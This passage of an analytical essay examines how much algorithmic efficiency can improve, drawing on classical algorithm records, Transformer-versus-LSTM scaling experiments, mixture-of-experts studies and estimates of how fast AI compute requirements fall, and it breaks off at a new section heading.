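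Growth rates can also overstate an improvement, because they leave out constant factors. If each step of an n log n method takes 1,000 times as long as a step of an n² method, the n log n method is slower on any list shorter than about 14,000 items. To check whether constants changed their results, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of their families, and found almost the same gains as before. One exception they found is the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990, which multiplies matrices with a better growth rate than its predecessors. As far as they know, nobody has ever implemented it or its successors, because the constants are so large.

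Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithmic improvement has been especially important in fields with large datasets, such as machine learning. This is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it because they excluded algorithms that give approximate answers, and trained neural networks give only approximate answers.

### How solving times changed on real problems

Grace looked at actual running times, which include constant factors, so she didn't have to assume any relation between problem size and gain. Her best evidence on difficulty comes from Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem is a logical formula with many true-or-false variables, and a solver is a program that has to find values that make the formula true or show that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, for example. A regular competition runs many solvers on a large set of problems and publishes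 the times.

Grace compared the best solving times for 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. Times fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second, 14% for those that had taken one to 100 seconds, and 24% for those that had taken longer. At these rates, solving times halve in about two and a half years for the slowest group and in more than seven for the quickest. Grace points out that if progress is faster on harder problems, it should slow on any one problem as that problem becomes easier.

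This is the most direct support in the classical record for faster progress on harder problems, but it has weaknesses. Grace notes that solving time is a noisy measure of difficulty, since a solver can reach an answer quickly by luck. A problem with an unlucky first result is put in the slow group and will probably be solved faster next time, even if solvers have not improved. The reverse applies to problems put in the quick group by a lucky first result. This alone would produce some of the pattern Grace found.

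Her results for randomly generated problems suggest that it may matter. The organisers generate new problems each time, so she compared types of problem rather than identical problems. For each type, she took the time within which a quarter of the problems were solved (the 25th percentile) and the time within which three quarters were solved (the 75th). At the 25th percentile, the slow types again improved most, but the types that started below one second took 57% longer two years later, which better solvers don't easily explain. At the 75th percentile, the pattern disappeared. Types between one and 100 seconds improved by 47% a year, and those above 100 seconds by only 25%. The faster group contained only four types, so this doesn't establish the reverse pattern either.

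Mixed integer programming shows a similar pattern. In these planning problems, such as assigning crews to flights, the program minimises a cost under constraints, and some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Grace reports that the solver CPLEX roughly doubled in speed each year between its 1991 and 2007 versions, on 1,852 problems from industry and elsewhere. Another solver, Gurobi, got faster across a range of problem sizes in its first year.

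Newer figures from its developer separate the harder problems. Gurobi's *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* compares version 13.0 with version 12.0:

| Type of problem | Speed-up on all models above 1 second | Speed-up on models above 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed integer, linear | 8.2% | 15.9% |
| Mixed integer, quadratic | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Linear, without whole-number constraints | 0.6% | 3.9% |

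The slower models gained more in all three categories, although these results come from a vendor's own tests of one release. Gurobi reports another 26% gain on mixed integer problems from version 14.0 but does not break that figure down by difficulty.

Solver benchmarks that show fast progress on hard problems also have a selection effect, because they include only problems that were eventually solved. Gurobi reports an 84-fold speed-up since version 1.1, measured on 3,370 models in the group above 100 seconds. It left out 2,355 models that none of its versions could solve within the time limit, or about seven for every ten it measured. Leaving them out is reasonable, since a speed-up can't be calculated from two unknown times. CPLEX's test set had also lost a few problems that were too hard, along with many that were too easy.

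João Marques-Silva's collection of historical SAT solving times includes two problems that the best solver of 1994 had not finished after 3,000 seconds. Two years later, one of them, aim200-2_0-no-1, took a hundredth of a second. The other, c6288, was still unsolved in 2001, and a solver from 2008 could not finish it in 1,800 seconds. Marques-Silva chose his examples to illustrate fast progress, and one problem may have been much harder than the other even though both exceeded the time limit. Still, nobody could have told from the 1994 times alone which one would soon become trivial.

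Progress in factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number, is harder to interpret. According to Grace, the record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or roughly 5.5 digits a year. The computing time behind a record also grew about 10,000-fold after 1990, so the gains reflect better algorithms, faster machines and larger budgets together, and she could not find a good way to separate them. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring*, a revised version of her work, adds that people seem to have pursued longer numbers fairly consistently, so the record at least reflects deliberate effort rather than a by-product of other research.

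A rough calculation still shows that better algorithms account for much of the progress in factoring. The simplest method tries every possible divisor up to the square root, which takes up to 10^10 divisions for a 20-digit number and 10^111 for a 222-digit one. No conceivable amount of computing power could carry out 10^111 divisions. Better methods also gain more on longer numbers. The number field sieve, the best general method on ordinary computers, overtakes the older quadratic sieve only at around 100 digits, and its advantage then keeps growing.

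### Hard problems with almost no room

For some problems, a mathematical proof establishes the efficiency ceiling. Suppose a program can sort a list only by comparing two items at a time. A list of n items can start in n! different orders, where n! means n × (n−1) × … × 1, and the program has to find out which one it has. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it leaves at least half of the remaining orders possible. The program therefore needs at least log(n!) comparisons, where log again counts halvings, and this is close to n log n.

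Sorting a million items by comparing them takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million, so the best possible method could save at most 2.5% of the comparisons. For a billion items, merge sort takes about 1,500 times as many comparisons, but the possible saving is less than 2%, so the much larger problem leaves no more room for improvement in percentage terms. Someone still using the n² method could save far more, especially on the longer list, but only because a much better method already exists.

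Even this proof holds only for methods that sort by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers in a small range, a program can count how often each value occurs and write the values out in order. Sherry and Thompson estimate that this method, called counting sort, takes about 4n steps, or 4 million for a million items. That is below the minimum for comparison sorts because counting sort uses the values themselves, not just which of two items is larger.

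Searching for a cipher key is a much harder problem, but algorithms for it have improved little. AES-128, a standard method of encrypting data, has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3 × 10^38. An attacker who has a message and its encrypted form can try keys until one fits. Cryptographers have studied AES since the late 1990s, and their best general shortcuts on ordinary computers reduce the work by a factor of only about four. The full search takes about as many trials as Cotra's Long horizon requirement has FLOP. She allowed 4 OOM of algorithmic improvement on that requirement, while more than two decades of work on AES has produced about 0.6 OOM.

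The sorting result is a proof, but nobody has proved that a much better attack on AES is impossible, and somebody may yet find one. Still, the cipher's designers set out to prevent the kind of shortcut that makes other problems easier, which explains the lack of progress.

### What makes a hard problem improvable

A combination lock illustrates such a shortcut. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 tries. With 38 dials there are 10^38 combinations, but a thief who can hear the clicks still needs at most 380 tries, a gain of about 35 OOM. Without clicks, the thief has to try the combinations one after another on either lock. Adding dials makes blind search take longer whether or not they click, but it adds room for a better method only if they do.

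The click is an example of *structure*, a regularity in the problem that lets a method skip or reuse work. In the maximum subarray problem, a method can use the best stretch ending at one number to find the best stretch ending at the next. A newspaper cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26, yet readers solve it with a pencil because common letters remain common after the replacement. AES offers no such hint, because a key with 127 of its 128 bits right decrypts a message to text that looks as random as the text from a key with half of them right.

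The efficiency ceiling therefore depends on how much of the problem's structure the best current method leaves unused. The problem's difficulty and the amount of compute that method uses are both poor guides to it. This also explains why a problem can have a lot of room for improvement one year and almost none a few years later without becoming any easier, as happened with the maximum subarray problem between 1977 and 1982.

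Nobody has proved a lower bound for AI training like the log(n!) bound for sorting. There is good reason to think that language and the physical world have structure that better algorithms could exploit, since nobody designed them to hide their regularities and neural networks could not learn from them otherwise. But that supports some room for improvement under all of Cotra's hypotheses. To justify more room under the hypotheses that require more compute, a modeller has to argue that better methods could avoid whatever makes the extra compute necessary.

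This is easiest to picture under the long horizon hypothesis. If the quality of most steps in a year-long project can be judged early, a method that waits for the final outcome wastes nearly all of its computation. If early signs reveal almost nothing about the outcome, the high compute requirement may be close to the minimum.

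## Do efficiency gains in AI training grow with the compute used?

A better training method may gain more in a larger run, just as a better sorting method gains more on a longer list. Researchers can test this by measuring how much models improve with more compute under the old and new methods. If they improve faster under the new method, its compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the run. This seems to have happened when researchers adopted the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Many smaller innovations seem to give a roughly constant gain, and some gains shrink in larger runs.

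### How the gap between two methods widens

Researchers usually compare training methods by *loss*, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). At a loss of 5.3, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5%. At 4.4, it gives about 1.2%. Text is never fully predictable, so loss has a floor above zero. The part above the floor, the *reducible loss*, tends to fall as a power of the training compute C:

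old method: reducible loss = A × C^(−a)

new method: reducible loss = B × C^(−b)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the new method needs the same fraction of the old method's compute at every scale. If b is larger, the fraction keeps shrinking. Suppose the old method needs compute C to reach some loss and the new method needs C*. Setting the two losses equal gives A × C^(−a) = B × C*^(−b), so C* grows as C^(a/b), and the gain C/C* grows as

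C^(1 − a/b)

For example, suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.2, and both methods need 10^16 FLOP to reach a reducible loss of 4. Halving that loss takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much compute with the old method and 2^5 = 32 times as much with the new one.

| Reducible loss | Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^16 | 10^16 | none |
| 2 | 10^19 | 3 × 10^17 | 32× |
| 1 | 10^22 | 10^19 | about 1,000× |

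Here 1 − a/b is 0.5, so each extra OOM of compute under the old method adds half an OOM of gain. The gain grows from the first row to the last because people use the same two methods in larger runs, which requires no new discoveries.

### The Transformer's lead over the LSTM

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. For the old method, they used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can directly access every earlier token in its window.

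They trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar size, on the same web text. For each design, they tuned the learning rate, took the lowest loss at each level of compute, and fitted a power law to those points, assuming the loss can't fall below 1.9. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM but only about 1,700 times with a Transformer. By the formula above, the Transformer's gain grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute.

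The Transformer's efficiency gain was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a stricter threshold of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives about 77×. The exact values depend on the fitting. Gundlach and colleagues got 5.9× at the 5.3 threshold when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves.

### Smaller innovations since the Transformer

To find out how much other innovations contribute, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced one component of a Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The model had 3.6 million parameters. These were some of the gains:

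| Innovation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a way of representing the positions of tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a different function inside each block | 1.17× |
| A better schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05× |

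Multiplying such figures together overstates the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed four components back to their older versions at once, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the same method predicted 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may run worse there than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed.

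The efficiency gains from these smaller innovations also grow little with compute. The Transformer with older components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one, so a thousandfold increase in compute would raise the gain by only about a third. The choice of optimiser also made little difference to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues did not run a separate scaling test for every component, so a growing gain from one innovation could in principle offset a shrinking gain from another.

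### Splitting compute between model and data

A gain can also grow with compute when the network's design stays the same and only the training recipe changes. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so developers must divide their compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. In 2022, the DeepMind team that trained the Chinchilla model found that developers should increase model size and data by about the same proportion.

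Gundlach and colleagues did not test this change by experiment. They took the Chinchilla formula for loss as correct and calculated how much compute the Kaplan recipe wastes. Their equations give the following results:

| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan recipe | Chinchilla recipe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2× |
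| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18× |

In large runs, the Kaplan recipe trains a large model on too little text. Its reducible loss then falls with training compute C as roughly C^-0.076, compared with C^-0.154 for the Chinchilla recipe. Chinchilla's efficiency gain over Kaplan therefore grows as roughly C^0.51, faster than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. In small runs, the gain falls from about 2.6× at 10^16 FLOP to almost nothing around 10^19 FLOP, and only then starts to grow.

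Kaplan's error also shows the risk of extrapolation, since later researchers traced it partly to the small size of his team's experiments. The recipe was close to optimal near 10^19 FLOP, so it wasted little compute at that scale, but it wasted a lot in runs thousands of times larger.

### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and estimated that, at 2023 compute levels, the best methods needed 3,360× less compute than an LSTM. The change from LSTMs to Transformers trained by the Kaplan recipe contributes 352×, and the Chinchilla rebalancing contributes 3.7×. Together, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, counted in orders of magnitude. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from innovations whose gains they treat as constant.

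Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, about 6.5 times this total. Better data, better tokenization and many small innovations could explain the difference.

These figures come from the current version of the paper. Forethought's note on scale-dependent algorithms cites an older version and gives the Transformer's gain as 6×, 28× and 91×, instead of the current 7.9×, 29× and 77×. The note's total is 21,400×, but for a longer period that ends in 2025.

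The total efficiency gain is very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so their share of the total is more certain than the total itself.

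There are other reasons for caution:

- The largest runs used around 10^17 FLOP, about a million times less than GPT-3. The extrapolation assumes that both power laws continue unchanged far beyond the data.
- The LSTM had a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues did check a two-layer version, which performed worse at every scale they tested, but that doesn't show that one layer would remain the best choice in runs a million times larger.
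- Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and found little to guide them on LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. For Transformers, an independent study with the same tokeniser found similar exponents, from 0.092 to 0.106.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows 4.2-fold a year. If their scaling exponents are right, this growth would widen the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM by about 75% a year, even if nobody found a better algorithm. Someone comparing each year's models with an LSTM would count this as steady algorithmic progress.

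### Innovations that need large runs

The Chicago literature review and experiments that Epoch AI described in a guest post address the same question for a wider range of innovations. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an innovation "compute-dependent" if it helps little or even hurts in small runs and helps a lot in large ones. They call it "compute-independent" if it helps about equally at both scales. They classified innovations mainly from the literature, then tested several on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

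| Innovation | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

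Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory when people run the finished model. Both needed more compute than the ordinary method in the smaller model and nearly the same amount in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as confirmation of their classification, but neither innovation saved compute at either size, and the gains that were supposed to stay constant shrank, with the combined gain falling by almost half. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend, especially since the team stopped training after 50,000 steps and a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000.

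Sanderson and colleagues take their higher estimates from earlier papers. For the Transformer they give 20× to 50×, because the original version matched the best earlier translation systems with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19, and a larger version had an even larger advantage. These comparisons show that the gain was large in 2017, but not how it changes with compute. They partly attribute the Transformer's advantage to its ability to process all tokens at once. Processing tokens this way makes training faster on parallel chips but doesn't reduce the FLOP needed, so it can't explain a growing compute-equivalent gain.

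Epoch AI's post attributes perhaps 99% of historical gains to compute-dependent innovations. Multiplying the paper's estimates gives 86% to 89%, measured in orders of magnitude. This range includes the 88% from Gundlach and colleagues, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the Transformer contributes the most to both calculations.

### Mixture of experts

Among innovations since the Transformer, *mixture-of-experts* models provide the best evidence of efficiency gains that grow with compute. An ordinary, or dense, network uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters for the same compute per token.

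*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) reports more than 100 experiments on models with up to 3.7 billion parameters. It estimates a gain of 20× over dense Transformers when the mixture-of-experts model uses 10^20 FLOP, and extrapolates to a gain of more than 40× above 10^25 FLOP. Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) and also found that the gain grows as a power of compute. They fitted their formula to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and predicted a gain of over 7× at 10^22. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model performed slightly better with about one-seventh of the compute. This confirms the predicted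 size of the gain, but not that the gain grows with compute, because they compared only one pair of models.

Both gains grow much more slowly with compute than the Transformer's lead over the LSTM. One doubles between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, or grows by about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute. The formula from Tian and colleagues implies that the other grows by roughly 25% for each tenfold increase. The Transformer's lead grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in its own compute.

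Earlier researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. One team found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models shrinks with scale, and another found that dense models eventually overtake them. Krajewski and colleagues attribute these results to the earlier experiments keeping training data fixed as the models grew and making each expert as large as the layer it replaced. When they let both vary, the advantage grew with scale. So whether a gain grows or shrinks can depend on how well researchers tune the method at each scale, which is also the main worry about the LSTM baseline.

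Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests that under some conditions, adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and hardly affects the exponent. In that case, the efficiency gain would stay roughly constant as compute grows.

Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of at most 2× for mixture of experts, based on older comparisons. Forethought argues that this understates how much of past progress depended on scale. Forethought seems right about the direction, but estimates of the gain range from less than 2× to 20×, so the size of the correction is very uncertain.

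### When more compute makes a gain disappear

Data filtering is one efficiency gain that shrinks as training compute grows. Developers usually discard most of the text they collect from the web, because a model trained on better text needs less compute to reach a given loss. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared five filters against no filtering on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low but the best results when there was enough compute.

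The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens. A developer with too little compute to train on the whole sample loses nothing by discarding the worst of it. A developer with more compute soon has to repeat the same 14 million tokens, even though a model could still learn from the discarded text. Even documents with their words in random order could help. When Mohri and colleagues added them to the sample, models with 330 million parameters eventually did better than on the original sample alone, except with the largest addition, which had not caught up when training stopped.

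The amount of compute at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text depends on how much text is available. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook one of the standard filters after about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, but took roughly ten passes through a 10-billion-token one. For the full 240-trillion-token collection, Mohri and colleagues project a crossover near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs they cite. Filtering could therefore remain useful for years, but anyone who assumes that the gain measured in small runs stays constant would overestimate how much compute filtering saves in very large ones.

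Developers are likely to keep methods that help more in large runs and drop those that stop helping. Innovations in today's best models will therefore show gains that grow with compute more often than a random sample of everything researchers have tried. This selection matters little for explaining past progress, but a modeller should not assume that a typical new idea will help more at larger scale.

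### From loss to capability

All these measurements are of *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lower loss generally comes with better test performance, but the same reduction in loss can improve one skill a lot and another only a little. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) notes that the benefits of scaling mixture-of-experts models vary strongly between tasks. A 20× efficiency gain in reaching a given loss therefore may not be a 20× gain in learning to write software.

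Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the successful attempts. The benefit should grow with the size of the underlying model, because stronger models succeed more often. If a weak model solves a problem once in a million attempts, nearly all the compute used on those attempts is wasted, whereas a model that solves it once in ten gets useful feedback almost immediately. Forethought also points to findings that small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance than larger ones that train for longer.

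Forethought considers this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, since nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning at different scales. Such an experiment would be hard to design because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training, any of which could affect the result. Reinforcement learning may also mainly help models with unfamiliar problems, and there is no agreed way to measure that ability. If its gain turned out to be the same at every scale, scale-dependent methods could still explain most of the progress in pre-training but much less of the progress in what AI systems can do.

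### Gains relative to which method?

A scale-dependent gain also depends on which method it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The gain over LSTMs increases every year, but the gain over dense Transformers stays at an assumed 2×, so there is no progress by that measure. A laboratory that already uses Transformers gets no additional benefit from the growing gain over LSTMs.

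Whether efficiency gains grow with compute matters most in forecasts where compute stops growing. Using the older figures, Forethought calculates that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, and that most of the 155× would have come from the switch to Transformers.

This does not necessarily mean that future progress at constant compute would be slow. Forethought suggests that different improvements may be worthwhile at each level of compute. There could then be many more improvements available at 10^32 FLOP than at 10^27, or far fewer, and past progress would be a poor guide to the number at either scale. Larger runs may also make good ideas easier to recognise. At a scale where a well-built Transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient,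 and researchers would almost certainly notice the difference. Forethought concludes that limiting the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress more than people had thought, and that restricting research while runs keep growing would slow it less.

### More compute is not the same as a harder task

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM was larger at a loss of 4.4 than at 5.3. The lower loss is harder to reach, but it also takes more compute, so these experiments can't show whether difficulty itself adds to the gain.

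A calculation with two imaginary tasks separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of compute. On task X, the old and new methods have exponents of 0.1 and 0.2, as in the earlier example. On task Y, the exponents are 0.05 and 0.1. The two methods perform equally at 10^16 FLOP on both tasks. From there, halving the reducible loss with the old method takes about a million times as much compute on Y, but only about a thousand times as much on X, so Y is much harder. The new method's efficiency gain at the halved loss is about 1,000× on Y and 32× on X. But if the old method uses 10^22 FLOP on each task, the gain is 1,000× on both. The exponents enter the formula only as a ratio, which is the same for X and Y, so Y gains more only when it uses more compute.

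This supports Cotra's assumption if a "harder" task is one that takes more compute to learn, because a new method with a better exponent will save more compute on such a task. The rate of 0.28 OOM of gain per OOM of compute happens to be close to the slope of 0.23 in her ceilings. But that rate describes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which researchers had already made by 2020, so her starting requirements should already include its benefit. Further gains after 2020 have to come from later changes, such as the Chinchilla recipe or methods that nobody has found yet.

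The evidence does not support assuming more room for efficiency gains on tasks that take the same compute to learn but are harder in another way, such as having no clear benchmark. Testing this would require applying the same two methods to several tasks and comparing the gains at equal compute. The uneven benefits of mixture of experts suggest that the gains would vary by task, but not that they would be larger on harder tasks.

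## Does the compute needed fall faster at higher levels of capability?

Without a controlled experiment, the best evidence on whether harder tasks see more algorithmic progress is how much less compute people need each year to repeat old results. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, relied on such records when he criticized Cotra's use of AlexNet. He wrote in 2026 that later research had shown that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks.

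His claim is about how fast algorithms improve, not how much they can improve in total. Still, a higher efficiency ceiling for harder tasks would be more plausible if progress on those tasks were also faster.

### Where the order of magnitude comes from

Alexander's own figures show a smaller difference. The compute needed for AlexNet-level accuracy fell by about 1.7× a year, compared with 3× a year for frontier AI, an Epoch AI figure that *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* uses to update Davidson's model. Measured in orders of magnitude, the frontier rate is about twice as fast (0.48 a year compared with 0.23). Alexander estimates that Cotra's rate was only about 1.3× a year, because she deliberately slowed the AlexNet rate. That adjustment contributed about as much to the error as the choice of AlexNet did. Alexander argues in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that her date would still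 have been much too late if she had rounded the rate up instead of down.

He does not describe the research he had in mind, but two findings from 2025 come close. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, concludes that progress for small-scale models was several orders of magnitude smaller than people had thought. But this finding is about the size of training runs, not the difficulty of tasks.

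The other is an estimate that the compute needed to match recent language models falls by 16× to 60× a year, at least ten times the AlexNet rate. But it comes from different years, a different kind of model and a different way of measuring, and any of these could explain the gap even if difficulty has no effect.

### Images, translation and text

Hernandez and Brown made several comparisons besides the one with AlexNet:

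| Capability to repeat | Period | Fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 7 years | 44× | 16 months |
| Image recognition at ResNet-50's level | 4 years | 10× | 17 months |
| Translation at the level of Seq2Seq | 3 years | 61× | 6 months |
| Translation at the level of GNMT | 1 year | 9× | 4 months |
| Go at the level of AlphaGo Zero | 1 year | 8× | 4 months |

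The two image targets give the cleanest comparison across difficulty, because both were measured on the same test with the same method. Matching ResNet-50 is the harder target. An efficient network from 2019 needed four passes through the training images to match AlexNet, while a slightly larger version needed 71 to match ResNet-50. Yet the compute needed to reach each target halved in almost the same time. This pair shows no sign of faster progress at the higher level, though it is only one pair, and the ResNet-50 figure rests on a quick comparison of two models.

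The translation results give Alexander only weak support. The compute needed to match GNMT, Google's 2016 system, fell faster than the compute needed to match Seq2Seq, which was less capable. But both series end with the Transformer in 2017, and a series that begins one year before a major invention will show a higher rate than one that begins three years before it, however difficult the target. The Go figure has a similar problem, since it reflects one group's work over a single year.

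The measured rate of progress also depends heavily on the method. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) studied more than a hundred computer vision models on the same image test and found that better algorithms contributed as much as doubling compute every nine months. Over seven years, that would be a gain of about 650×, compared with the 44× that Hernandez and Brown measured. The task was no harder, but Hernandez and Brown tracked the least compute needed to reach a single score, while Erdil and Besiroglu estimated progress across many models and scores.

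Small choices can change the measured efficiency gain. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30× instead of 44×. They also changed how the learning rate fell during training for the newer models, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

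Two studies come closest to comparing vision and language with similar methods. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months in vision. Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, estimated eight months for language models from 2012 to 2023. These estimates are nearly the same, but the 90% interval for language runs from about two months to 22, so the true halving times could differ greatly in either direction.

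Investment could explain some of what remains. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and that people agreed had seen large progress. They suspected that other tasks of this kind would show similar rates. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, so a series that covers later years reflects more research per year. An early vision series and a late language series therefore differ in research effort as well as in task.

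### Twelve levels of one index

A better test would follow several levels of capability on the same scale. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes closest. Its author, Aaron Scher, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks.

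For each level of the index, he looked for models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through these record-setters to see how fast the requirement fell:

| Index level | Fall (OOM a year) | Fall per year | Record-setters | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 16× | 7 | 29 months |
| 10 | 1.85 | 70× | 3 | 13 months |
| 15 | 1.04 | 11× | 6 | 28 months |
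| 20 | 0.93 | 9× | 8 | 28 months |
| 25 | 2.32 | 210× | 7 | 12 months |
| 30 | 1.22 | 17× | 5 | 9 months |
| 35 | 1.41 | 26× | 5 | 8 months |
| 40 | 1.22 | 16× | 6 | 8 months |
| 45 | 4.48 | 30,000× | 6 | 7 months |
| 50 | 0.32 | 2× | 2 | 5 weeks |
| 55 | 1.05 | 11× | 2 | 7 weeks |
| 60 | 0.75 | 6× | 2 | 8 weeks |

The median of these rates is 16× a year. Scher also calculated a weighted average of about 57× a year, choosing the weights by his own judgement and giving none to levels 50 to 60.

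The rate does not rise or fall steadily with capability. Its median is about 13× a year for the four lowest levels, 26× for the next five and 6× for the three highest. Without the three highest, which Scher's weights exclude, the rate looks somewhat faster at higher levels. Scher also remarked, after repeating the analysis with finer steps, that high levels seemed to have higher rates. But the nine remaining estimates are noisy and share many of the same models, so they are weak evidence for a twofold rise, let alone a tenfold one.

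The lowest rows also have a bias that could hide a faster fall at higher levels. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and is the first model in the data above levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, so all four series start with its very large training run. Weaker models had probably reached the lowest levels earlier with less compute, but they lacked either a score or a compute estimate. Starting from GPT-4 therefore exaggerates the compute needed to reach level 5 in early 2023 and how fast it fell afterwards.

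When Scher kept only the models with the most reliable compute estimates, the rates at levels 5 and 10 dropped from 16× and 70× to about 3× and 1.2×, while those at levels 15 and 20 rose to 33× and 40×. This version of his data favours Alexander most, since the two easiest levels are now among the slowest. However, level 30 is slower than level 15, and level 50, at 2×, is about as slow as the two easiest levels. A rule that progress speeds up with difficulty would still fail over most of the range.

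Short series also exaggerate recent progress. Suppose researchers find one technique that cuts the compute needed tenfold at every level of capability. This multiplies the estimated yearly reduction by 2.7 in a series that lasts 28 months, and by 32 in one that lasts eight months. High levels have short series because nobody had reached them earlier, so any recent burst of progress will look larger there. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 240 million.

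### Inefficient pioneers

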